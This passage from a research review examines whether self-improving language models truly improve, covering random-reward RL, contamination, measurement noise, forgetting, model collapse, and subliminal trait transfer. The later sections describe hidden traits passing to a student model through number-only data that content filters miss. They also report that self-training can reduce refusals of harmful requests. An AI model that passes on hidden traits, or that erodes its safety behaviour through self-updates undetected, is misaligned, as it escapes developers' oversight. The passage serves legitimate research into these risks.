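where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 100.2, it earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.899.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. On five-step problems, random and incorrect rewards sometimes produced small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the format. These gains faded on ten-step problems.

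They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the experiment changes two things at once, because long decimal calculations are both new to the model and much harder for it than a typical MATH-500 problem. A better test would use new problems that the model already solves fairly often.

### Skill without memory

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a test of this kind. They measure a model's prior skill by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate is

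pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one right answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The researchers looked for tasks where the models had high pass@k but showed no sign of contamination. One was Operation, part of a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete an Operation question when given its beginning. The table compares Operation with MATH-500 and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models found very hard. Scores are in percent, and the Llama model is the instruction-tuned version.

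| Model and test | Before | Correct reward | Random | Format only | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

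Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so they can produce gains without contamination and in models other than Qwen. Correct rewards always did best, and on the puzzles they were the only ones that helped much, except that random rewards added 8.7 points to Qwen's very low score. Llama's gain from random rewards on Operation may come mostly from learning the format, since rewarding format alone worked about as well. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because it gained more than twice as much from random rewards as from format rewards.

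### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use random rewards to find out what a model is ready to learn. They took saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its original training and trained each on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards. The table gives the average gain in points after 500 steps.

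| Version of OLMo-2 | Correct reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of mid-training, on more selective data | not given here | 26.8 |

The last figure is an average of eight runs that varied widely. Four of them rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Later versions were no more reliable. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

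Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They trained the last two versions in the table on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the older version, the newer one gained 4.5 points on average and the older one 0.6. When they came from the newer version, the newer one gained 13.7 and the older one 2.9. Since both versions learned from the same answers each time, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

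In another experiment, the researchers replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and the required answer format. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never went above 23%. The model can't have learned to solve particular problems from meaningless questions, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned a more reliable way of producing answers. The 68.5% should be treated with caution because, although the random rewards contain no information about correctness, picking the best run by its test score does use the right answers.

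These studies agree that random rewards can only strengthen what a model can already do, and that the result depends heavily on the model. They disagree about how much of the gain is due to memory. Contamination may well contribute on MATH-500, but it can't explain all the gains, because they also appear on Operation and on newly generated problems. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, since the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

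### Controls for self-chosen updates

A model that writes its own exercises or grades its own answers could get the same kind of gain. Each explanation calls for a different check:

| Possible source of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Training strengthens an existing habit | The same training with random rewards, repeated several times |
| The model remembers the test | New problems that it can already partly solve |
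| The effect is specific to one model family | The same training on a second family |
| The model has learned a format | The original model with a prompt that fixes only the format, and a scoring program that reads every answer style |

TTRL, in which the model trains on its own majority answers, has had the most scrutiny. Shao and colleagues repeated it on ten models and found strong gains on Qwen but often none elsewhere. *Mirage or Method?* found that TTRL raised scores on Operation by 28.4 points for Qwen and 23.2 for Llama, but barely raised them on SynLogic. TTRL can therefore work without contamination and outside the Qwen family, but it seems to need a model that already has some skill at the task. Its original main result, on AIME 2024, is less convincing because it used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete a fifth of those questions from memory.

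Comparing majority voting with random rewards shows how much the vote itself contributes. In *Mirage or Method?*, majority voting raised Qwen's MATH-500 score 11.9 points more than random rewards did, and it improved Llama's score while random rewards lowered it. On the Operation task, majority voting beat random rewards by only 2.8 points for Qwen and did slightly worse for Llama. Random-reward runs vary enough that these small differences don't show that voting helped on Operation.

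There is less evidence about systems that also invent their exercises. Absolute Zero tested a second model family, Llama, which gained much less than Qwen. R-Zero compared trained and untrained challengers, which tests the choice of questions but not the solver's reward. Its main models came from the Qwen3 family, where *Reasoning or Memorization?* found similar signs of memorization. Neither Shao and colleagues nor *Mirage or Method?* retested these two systems. Self-written exercises don't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorized a benchmark could reproduce its questions as new exercises.

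Reinforcement learning may do more than bring out old abilities. In the RandomCalculation experiment, training with correct rewards took the model beyond the best of its 16 attempts before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By that measure, training helped even when the models had up to 1,024 attempts per question. But both results come from rewards based on true answers, so they are weak evidence about what a model can learn from its own votes.

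Eliciting an existing ability can still be useful. Someone who asks a question once benefits if the model now gives an answer it used to find only occasionally, just as the direct weight edits helped by getting models to finish their answers. If a prompt has the same effect, it takes less compute than a weight update and is easier to undo. An update that only elicits existing abilities also leaves less for the next update to elicit, so a large first gain is poor evidence that further rounds will keep improving the model.

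## Can measurement error pass for self-improvement?

A language model's test score can rise between two evaluations even without training. To show that a model improved itself, researchers need to know how much the score would have changed without it. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for three kinds of self-training. In its tests, a model with unchanged weights seemed to learn new problems and forget old ones, and some common measures could not distinguish it from a trained model.

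### A model that never trained

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B before and after three rounds of training, and gave the same tests to a frozen copy that received no training. Any change in the frozen copy's results is measurement error. Its results are the null, the outcome expected if training has no effect.

A simple way to track learning is to ask each question once before training and once after. Xu and colleagues did this with the frozen model on 200 MATH-500 problems, at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick its most likely token. The frozen model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most such changes come from batching, because processing several requests together slightly changes the arithmetic. When the server handled 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 answers switched between right and wrong, compared with four when it handled one at a time. *ReasonBENCH*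 (2025) also reports that scores vary between runs at a temperature of zero.

Researchers also count, as a sign of new ability, the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. By this measure, the frozen model "newly solved" 7 of 25 AIME problems, with one right answer in 128 attempts on each of the 7. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts.

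On this measure, STaR solved 32.0% of the previously unsolved problems, and three runs of majority-vote training solved between 16.7% and 36.4%. When Xu and colleagues compared the frozen model with itself 110 times, the results ranged from 0 to 36.4%, so the measure gives no evidence that either method added new abilities.

Requiring two right answers instead of one does not eliminate the problem. It cut the frozen model's new solutions from seven to none in one comparison, but the average across all 110 comparisons was still 5.8%. The null is itself an estimate, so it needs repeated measurement. Repeating it takes little extra work because every training run starts with a test of the untrained model. Xu and colleagues had eleven such tests. Estimates from only four of them ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, and nine were needed to stay within two percentage points of the final figure.

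### Which gains were real

For a more reliable test, the researchers pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each AIME problem. They then checked whether the trained model succeeded significantly more often in its 128 attempts at each problem. Testing 60 problems gives 60 chances of a false alarm, so they set the threshold to limit the expected share of detections that were false to 5%. When they treated each of the eleven untrained evaluations as if it came from a trained model, the test detected no improvements.

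They applied it to their own versions of three self-training methods: STaR, fine-tuning on answers that match the majority vote, and reinforcement learning with the same vote as the reward, as in TTRL. For comparison, they trained the model on correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the methods used the same training problems, and the fine-tuning methods kept similar numbers of examples.

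| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems improved, of 60 | Improved among the 22 rarely or never solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Stronger model's solutions, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None, eleven tests | – | 0 | 0 |

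Every self-training run therefore produced some real gains, but almost all were on problems that the model could already solve sometimes. The stronger model's solutions helped much more with the 22 hardest problems, which the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the larger overall gain. The comparison was inconclusive on the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved.

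Xu and colleagues also counted the problems that the model stopped solving after training, using 1,163 problems that it solved roughly half the time. STaR raised accuracy on these problems from 55.0% to 60.6%, gaining 149 problems and losing 106. Majority-vote fine-tuning gained 145 and lost 88. The frozen model, tested the same number of times, typically gained ten and lost eight, so the gains and losses from training are far larger than measurement error.

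The audit doesn't overturn any published score, since the researchers reimplemented the methods and trained for only three rounds. They also used only one model, and the training problems were much easier than AIME, so progress on the hardest problems was unlikely from the start. Systems that write their own exercises might do better.

### How much a score varies by chance

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 problems. The standard error of its score is

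√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly 95% of scores would fall within 7 points of the true value. The difference between two models, each tested on its own 200 problems, has a standard error of √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points. An observed gain of 5 points is then weak evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, a researcher would need about 1,600 problems per model. Giving both models the same problems, as in the paired test that Fan and colleagues used for weight edits, usually reduces that number.

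The formula treats the 200 problems as a random sample from a larger pool. Scores vary less when a model repeats the same problems than when it gets a new sample. A model that always solved half of the 200 and never solved the rest would score exactly 50% every time. Averaging many answers to each problem makes the score on those problems more precise, but it doesn't make the problems more representative of the pool.

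In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in sampling. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The test has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend using at least ten seeds for tests this small. Noise of this size is too small to explain the 27-point gain that Zuo and colleagues got on AIME 2024 with TTRL, but a gain of three or four points from a single run on such a test is weak evidence of improvement.

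Small safety tests have the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues tested the effect of self-training with ten harmful requests, refusals seemed to fall by 10 points. They then used 50 requests, with four answers to each, and ran the test three times on the same stored models. For majority-vote fine-tuning, the refusal rate changed by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. Only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, and researchers who had run the test just that once could have reported a loss of safety. The data don't show that self-training is safe either, because even the larger test couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than about 11 points.

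### Luck in training

Repeating the test doesn't show how much the result depended on chance during training. The random seed determines the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study.

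Some self-training methods are more sensitive to the seed than others. On 175 problems, Xu and colleagues found that STaR gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points in all three runs. Majority-vote fine-tuning gained 4.0 points in the first run but lost 2.8 and 1.0 in the next two, so a paper based on the first run alone would have reported an improvement. Error bars calculated from a single run don't include this variation. The ratio of lost to newly solved problems differed across the three runs by about three times the width of a single run's error bars.

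Few studies repeat the whole process. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursive self-improvement. By their count, 22% ran the full loop at least twice and evaluated each run independently, while 60% tested the final system on tasks not used in any selection. A human coder also checked a random sample, and after a third reader settled the disagreements, the shares in that sample were 14% and 45%. The sample is small, but its figures may be more accurate, because an AI assistant did most of the coding for the full set and the third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 disagreements.

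### Keeping the best of many attempts

A system that proposes updates usually tests several and keeps the one that scores highest. Some of that score will be luck. Suppose the system tests 20 updates that have no real effect, and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the best will appear to beat the original by about 1.9 standard errors. On a test of 200 problems with 50% accuracy, that is about 6.6 percentage points.

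Chen and colleagues work out what happens if the system adopts each update that beats its current best. The score of the original model comes first, and the i-th score has a 1/i chance of being the highest so far. With N useless updates, the expected number adopted is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

which is 2.6 for 20 updates and 4.2 for 99. With 99 updates, the final score is on average 2.5 standard errors too high. The record would show several successive improvements even though the model had not improved at all.

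Real updates are often small changes to the same model, tested on the same problems, so their errors are correlated and the false gain is smaller. Testing the winning model and the original on fresh problems removes the bias, so a useless update shows no gain on average, though any single result is still noisy.

Fan and colleagues' best edit passes this check because its p-value on held-out problems is still very small after being multiplied by thirteen to account for every attempt. Their first edit, with p = 0.038, is less convincing. They submitted four edits, and if none had worked, the chance of at least one result this good would have been about 14%.

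### Reusing the test and choosing the checkpoint

Held-out problems stop being a fair test if researchers keep using them to choose updates. Ten rounds with 20 updates each give 200 chances for a lucky score on the same problems. Even if none of the updates improves the model, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.7 standard errors better than the original, or nearly 10 points in the 200-problem example.

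Chen and colleagues cite studies of the ImageNet image benchmark and Kaggle prediction contests that found less overfitting to reused tests than worst-case theory predicts. But they also cite self-improvement experiments in which up to 20.7% of promotions under existing evaluation methods were false. A rule called REUSE, which accounts for repeated use of the test data, reduced this to zero.

Something similar may have happened across the field with AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. One of them, LIMR, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8%, compared with 8.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this pattern overfitting, but contamination of the 2024 questions could also explain it.

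Choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, is another kind of selection. In one of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, AIME accuracy rose from 18.3% to 29.5% after the first round, then fell to 9.0% after the second. Reporting only the first round would show a gain of 11 points. The other two runs, with the same data and settings, scored 20.8% and zero after one round. By the end, all three runs had collapsed into endless repetition. Stopping early is reasonable, but the decision should be based on a separate set of problems, and every run should follow the same rule.

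### Weak comparisons

A new method can also look good because researchers tested the original model badly. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature alone could shift a model's score by up to 15 points. They therefore tuned the sampling settings for every model, including the originals, and used ten seeds on the smallest tests. They retested the three Open-RS models, which were trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B with reinforcement learning and had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original, and none of their gains was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same original, did improve reliably and reached 37.0%.

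The limit on answer length favours a method that mainly teaches a model to finish sooner, as the direct weight edits did, but it can also hide an improvement. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on the 1,163 problems, the model trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions copied that model's long-winded style, and the share of its answers that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Its final accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's, but accuracy among answers that finished had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%. This increase may overstate the improvement if the finished answers were mostly to easier problems, so a better check is to test both models again with a higher limit.

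Unequal compute is harder to notice. A self-improvement loop may run hundreds of trial updates, while the baseline it is compared with uses a single training run or none. The loop may then score higher only because it tried more updates. Ling and colleagues avoided this problem by trying as many random weight edits as model-generated ones.

To show that a model has become better at improving itself, researchers have to give the earlier and later versions of the proposer the same starting model and the same budget, then compare the models they produce. Otherwise the later version may do better only because its starting model was easier to improve. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four made this comparison.

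### What a convincing comparison would include

Xu and colleagues recommend that studies test a frozen model as many times as the trained one on every measure they report, and give the uncertainty in the result. They also recommend judging each problem by many answers, comparing it with a pooled baseline, recording answer lengths, and working out in advance how many problems the study needs. They recommend testing at least three training seeds on the same problems. Most of this needs no new experiments if a study has already tested the untrained model enough times.

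To show that the model's choice of update matters, a study also needs a second loop that chooses at random, for example among self-edits. Both loops should start from the same model and use the same total compute, including the compute used for failed proposals and for the tests that choose between proposals. If choosing at random uses less compute, the researchers can use the rest for more random updates or more training.

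The researchers would run each loop from the beginning with several seeds. Before the first run, they would set aside a final test and fix its answer limit, scoring program and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. They would use that test only after making every choice, and would report the result of every run, including any that collapsed or that they stopped early.

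## What goes wrong when updates accumulate?

Most of the systems described so far were tested after a single update or started each update from the original weights. A model that keeps learning would have to add each update to the ones before it. New training can then overwrite what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Repeated training on the model's own text can also make its output less varied. Experiments with self-written updates clearly show forgetting, but there is less evidence about the loss of variety.

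### SEAL on a stream of passages

Zweiger and colleagues gave their model eight passages, one at a time. The model wrote a self-edit for each passage, and they fine-tuned it on that self-edit and kept the new weights. After every update, they tested the model on all the passages it had seen so far. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, but the model did not collapse.

The paper's appendix gives standard errors of 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points for the accuracies in this test. A drop of a few points on one passage could be noise, so the evidence for forgetting is the overall decline across the eight updates.

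Results were much worse in a longer test. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 passages in sequence. Without any updates, the model answered 28.2% of the questions correctly. With updates, it correctly answered only 13.7% of the questions about a passage immediately after training on it. By the end of the sequence, its accuracy on the earlier passages was 1.3%.

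The model had therefore lost what it had learned from these passages, along with almost all of its original ability to answer questions about them. The 13.7% also suggests that the accumulated damage made new passages harder to learn. These results come from Wang and colleagues' own adaptation of SEAL, whose reward was not designed to preserve earlier knowledge.

Besides making a model forget facts, continual tuning can weaken its reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions, according to studies cited in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

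### Why new updates damage old knowledge

A network stores many facts in the same weights, so a change that teaches one fact can alter others. For example, suppose a unit with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its weights are (1, 0), so it has learned fact A, that the input (1, 0) should give 1. For fact B, the input (0.6, 0.8) should give 0, but the unit gives 0.6. Gradient steps on B alone move the weights along the direction of B's input until they reach (0.64, −0.48). B's output is now 0, but A's has fallen from 1 to 0.64.

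The update for B changed A's output because the two inputs overlap. It would not have done so if they were at right angles. The unit could have stored both facts, since the weights (1, −0.75) give the right output for each. Training on B alone missed that solution because B's loss contains no information about A.

In a large network, the same effect depends on the size and direction of each change. If the weights are at a minimum of the loss on old material, a small change Δ raises that loss by about

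½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. Suppose 100 updates have the same size and H is the same in all directions. If the updates are at right angles to each other, together they do about 100 times the damage of one. If they all point the same way, they do 10,000 times as much, as long as the approximation holds. (Generated adapters overlap heavily, which also makes them hard to merge.) Using LoRA doesn't remove the problem, because the next adapter can change the same directions as the last.

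Training on everything together avoids much of this damage. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) studies methods that change individual facts by editing the weights where a model stores them. Making 10,000 edits in one batch still works, but making them one after another works much worse. The paper proposes a sequential method that, at every step, produces exactly the same weights as the batch would. In the two-weight example, such a method would end at (1, −0.75). These edits are isolated facts supplied from outside, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for text a model writes itself.

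### Letting the model choose which layers to update

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting with SCoL, a method that trains a model to choose which of its layers to update. The model receives a passage and a list of its implications, then writes the numbers of up to ten of its 28 layers. The software trains LoRA adapters on those layers only and merges them into the weights. A frozen SEAL-trained model wrote the implications in advance, and people fixed the learning rate and the number of passes, so the model chooses only the layers.

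Each training round uses a stream of 50 passages. For each passage, the current model writes ten lists of layers, and the software fine-tunes a separate copy of the model with each list. The reward for the t-th passage is

r = Acc(new) − λ · average over earlier passages of (bₛ − Acc(s))

Here Acc(new) is the copy's accuracy on the current passage, Acc(s) is its accuracy on earlier passage s, and bₛ is the accuracy on passage s just after the model learned it. Suppose a copy gets 60% on the new passage, and its accuracy has fallen from 60% to 40% on one earlier passage and stayed at 40% on another. The average drop is 10 points, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

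The best copy becomes the model for the next passage, so damage from one update persists, unlike in SEAL's training, and can lower later rewards.

At the end of the stream, the researchers return to the weights from the start of the round and train them on pairs of better and worse lists. They use IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which resembles DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two lists. With their settings, training reaches this target when the likelihood of the better list relative to the worse one has risen to about 2.7 times its starting value. They chose IPO because fine-tuning on the best lists, as SEAL does, could make the model repeat itself. In one such run, the model wrote only 14 different lists for 100 passages, and immediate accuracy fell to 12.9%.

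The table shows results on 100 new passages after two rounds. Immediate accuracy is the model's accuracy just after it learns each passage, and retention is its accuracy on the earlier passages at the end of the stream.

| Method | Immediate accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| One adapter trained on all 100 passages together | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| SEAL, one passage after another | 13.7% | 1.3% |
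| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting (λ = 0) | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL (λ = 1) | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL slows forgetting and does far better than sequential SEAL, and the penalty for forgetting adds 5.8 points of retention. But after 100 passages, the model still answers fewer questions about the earlier passages than it would have without any updates.

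The last row suggests that the model's choices contribute little to retention. A fixed rule that always updates the last ten layers accounts for 18.8 of the 19.2 points by which SCoL beats SEAL on retention, and the remaining 0.4 points are well within the standard error of 1.3. The model's choices do improve immediate accuracy, by 6.6 points over the fixed rule, but the model may not need a different list for every passage to achieve this. After two more rounds of training, it wrote only 5 different lists for 100 passages, down from 82, yet immediate accuracy was 36.5%.

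In this test, training on all the passages together did worse than no update, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. They suggest that training on statements prepares a model poorly for answering questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because SEAL's joint training on 200 passages also used statements and raised accuracy. For SEAL, Zweiger and colleagues used more text per passage and tuned the settings for joint training, so Wang and colleagues' baseline is probably too weak.

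A second experiment used LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents. The model trained on one 2,048-token segment at a time and then answered a question without the document. No questions were available as a reward during training, so the researchers rewarded updates that made the new segment more probable without making earlier ones less so. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the unmodified model scored 29.5%, and ordinary sequential fine-tuning lowered the score to 23.0%. SCoL scored 37.0%, compared with 35.5% for the model with the document in its prompt and 41.5% for training on the whole document at once. The test had only 20 documents, so SCoL's small lead over prompting is weak evidence that it is better.

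SCoL's reward also takes much more compute to calculate as the stream grows. SCoL tests each candidate on the questions for every passage so far, so a round of 50 passages with ten candidates per passage requires 12,750 sets of questions. Doubling the length of the stream roughly quadruples that number.

### Checking each update

In SCoL, the model writes one list per passage, and the software applies it without checking the result. *STABLE* (2025) identifies the lack of such a check as a key limitation of SEAL. *STABLE* adds an acceptance test that measures each self-edit's effect, then rejects or scales down edits that would cause too much forgetting.

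Such a test needs to compare each updated model with scores recorded when the model first learned the material. If it instead compared each updated model only with the previous one, and allowed a 1% loss of earlier knowledge each time, 100 updates could each pass and together leave only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original knowledge. Like SEAL's reward, the test could also miss changes it doesn't measure, such as a change in the model's values.

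### Training on the model's own samples

Some kinds of training cause less forgetting than others. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning did less damage to a model's earlier abilities than fine-tuning on supplied answers when both methods reached the same performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

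An example shows why training on a model's own samples keeps this distance small. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in words 30% of the time, correctly with an equation 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 60%. Training only on its correct answers leads towards 75% words and 25% equations, where the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. Training on someone else's dataset of correct equations leads towards 100% equations, where the divergence is ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the first has changed much less.

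SEAL's outer loop should benefit from this, because the model learns to write more of its own successful self-edits in response to the same kind of prompt. The inner loop may not, even though it also trains on text that the model wrote. The model writes the self-edit while it can see the passage, then learns to produce that text without the passage. A model that hasn't seen the passage would be unlikely to write those sentences, so training on them can change the model about as much as training on outside data.

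*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a similar distinction on programming problems. In its method, SDPO, the model attempts a problem, and a second copy, the teacher, also sees feedback such as an error message. Training then moves the first copy's token probabilities towards the teacher's. SDPO balanced learning the new task and keeping old abilities better than GRPO did. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's answers instead taught it less and made it forget more. The same model produced all the text in both cases, so the important difference was whether the copy being trained had written the answers itself, without seeing the feedback.

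The same approach can add new knowledge. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) puts example answers or new information in the teacher's prompt and lets the model learn from its own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces, and a model has almost no chance of guessing, for example, an unfamiliar date. A teacher with the date in its prompt can correct the model's attempt.

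Researchers still disagree about how well these methods work over many tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports the claim that they cause almost no forgetting, and also discusses how they fail. Even if each update causes less forgetting, small losses can add up over many updates.

### Losing rare content

A model trained on its own text can also lose information that the text leaves out. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a language model on human text, trained the next one on text generated by the first, and so on. Rare content disappeared first, and later models also produced more errors.

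Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each generation of models trains only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the fact has a 37% chance of being absent from the first generated set. Once it is absent, later models cannot learn it. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and about 84% after ten.

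Later that year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that this result depends on throwing away the earlier data. They kept the original human data and added each generation's text to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times its value in the first generation. Accumulating the data also prevented collapse in their experiments with small language models. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

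Yang reports that a model can improve its pretraining with a single round of additional text, which it generates from a fixed collection of human documents. That result doesn't show what would happen if the model repeated the process many times.

A self-updating model may not match either experiment exactly. SEAL gets a new human-written passage for every self-edit, so it isn't learning only from its own earlier output. But it doesn't retrain on earlier passages or on its original training data, which makes forgetting the more immediate danger. R-Zero is closer to the setting that Shumailov and colleagues studied, because each round uses newly generated questions and no human data. In Absolute Zero, at least the answers come from outside the model.

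Experiments have shown some loss of variety in self-updating systems. SCoL's lists of layers became repetitive, and so did the templates in Cheong and colleagues' version of SEAL. Training on majority votes can make a model give the same answer to every question. None of these results shows that a self-updating model has lost rare knowledge, as the theory of model collapse predicts. A direct test would measure the model's recall of rare and common facts after every round, with and without the original data in the training mix.

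## Can self-written training data change a model's dispositions unintentionally?

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves across situations, such as honesty or willingness to refuse harmful requests. Training can change a disposition even when neither the developers nor the model intended it. The most direct evidence is that models trained on exercises they set themselves refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. Experiments with other kinds of training data suggest that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it, and that training on a narrow task can change behaviour far outside that task.

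### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. A teacher model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining continuations and ask it about its favourite animal. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher but never sees the instruction.

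In one of these experiments, the teacher model favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in as many as 50.4% afterwards. The training data contained only numbers, so checking self-written text for bad content may not be enough to keep a trait out of the model trained on it.

### Why shared starting weights matter

The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, while the student's have not changed. On a given input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

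η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, the student's first step therefore goes partly in the direction the teacher moved, or at right angles to it, but never the opposite way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for a teacher that has taken one gradient step on a task.

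Suppose a model has two weights. Its output on number sequences is w₁ + w₂, and its liking for cats is w₁. The teacher's w₁ has risen by 1, which raises both quantities by 1. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains only to match the teacher's number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.5. The student's liking for cats also rises by 0.5, although no training example involved cats. In a separately trained student, the liking for cats might depend on other weights, in which case the same training would leave it unchanged.

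The argument covers only a step near the shared starting weights and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes. It also doesn't directly cover the number experiment, where the teacher's trait comes from an instruction rather than a change in its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps connect the two cases. It finds that gradients on the cat-loving teacher's numbers weakly push the student's hidden state along a direction associated with the teacher's trait.

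When a model trains on its own text, the teacher and student start with the same weights. But subliminal learning passes on a difference between the two, and there is none if the model writes under ordinary conditions. The prompt could create one. SEAL's model writes self-edits with a passage and an instruction in its prompt, then trains on the self-edits without either. If the prompt also changed the model's manner, for instance by giving it a persona, training could make part of that change permanent. This is an inference from the number experiments, none of which used self-edits.

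### A fragile effect

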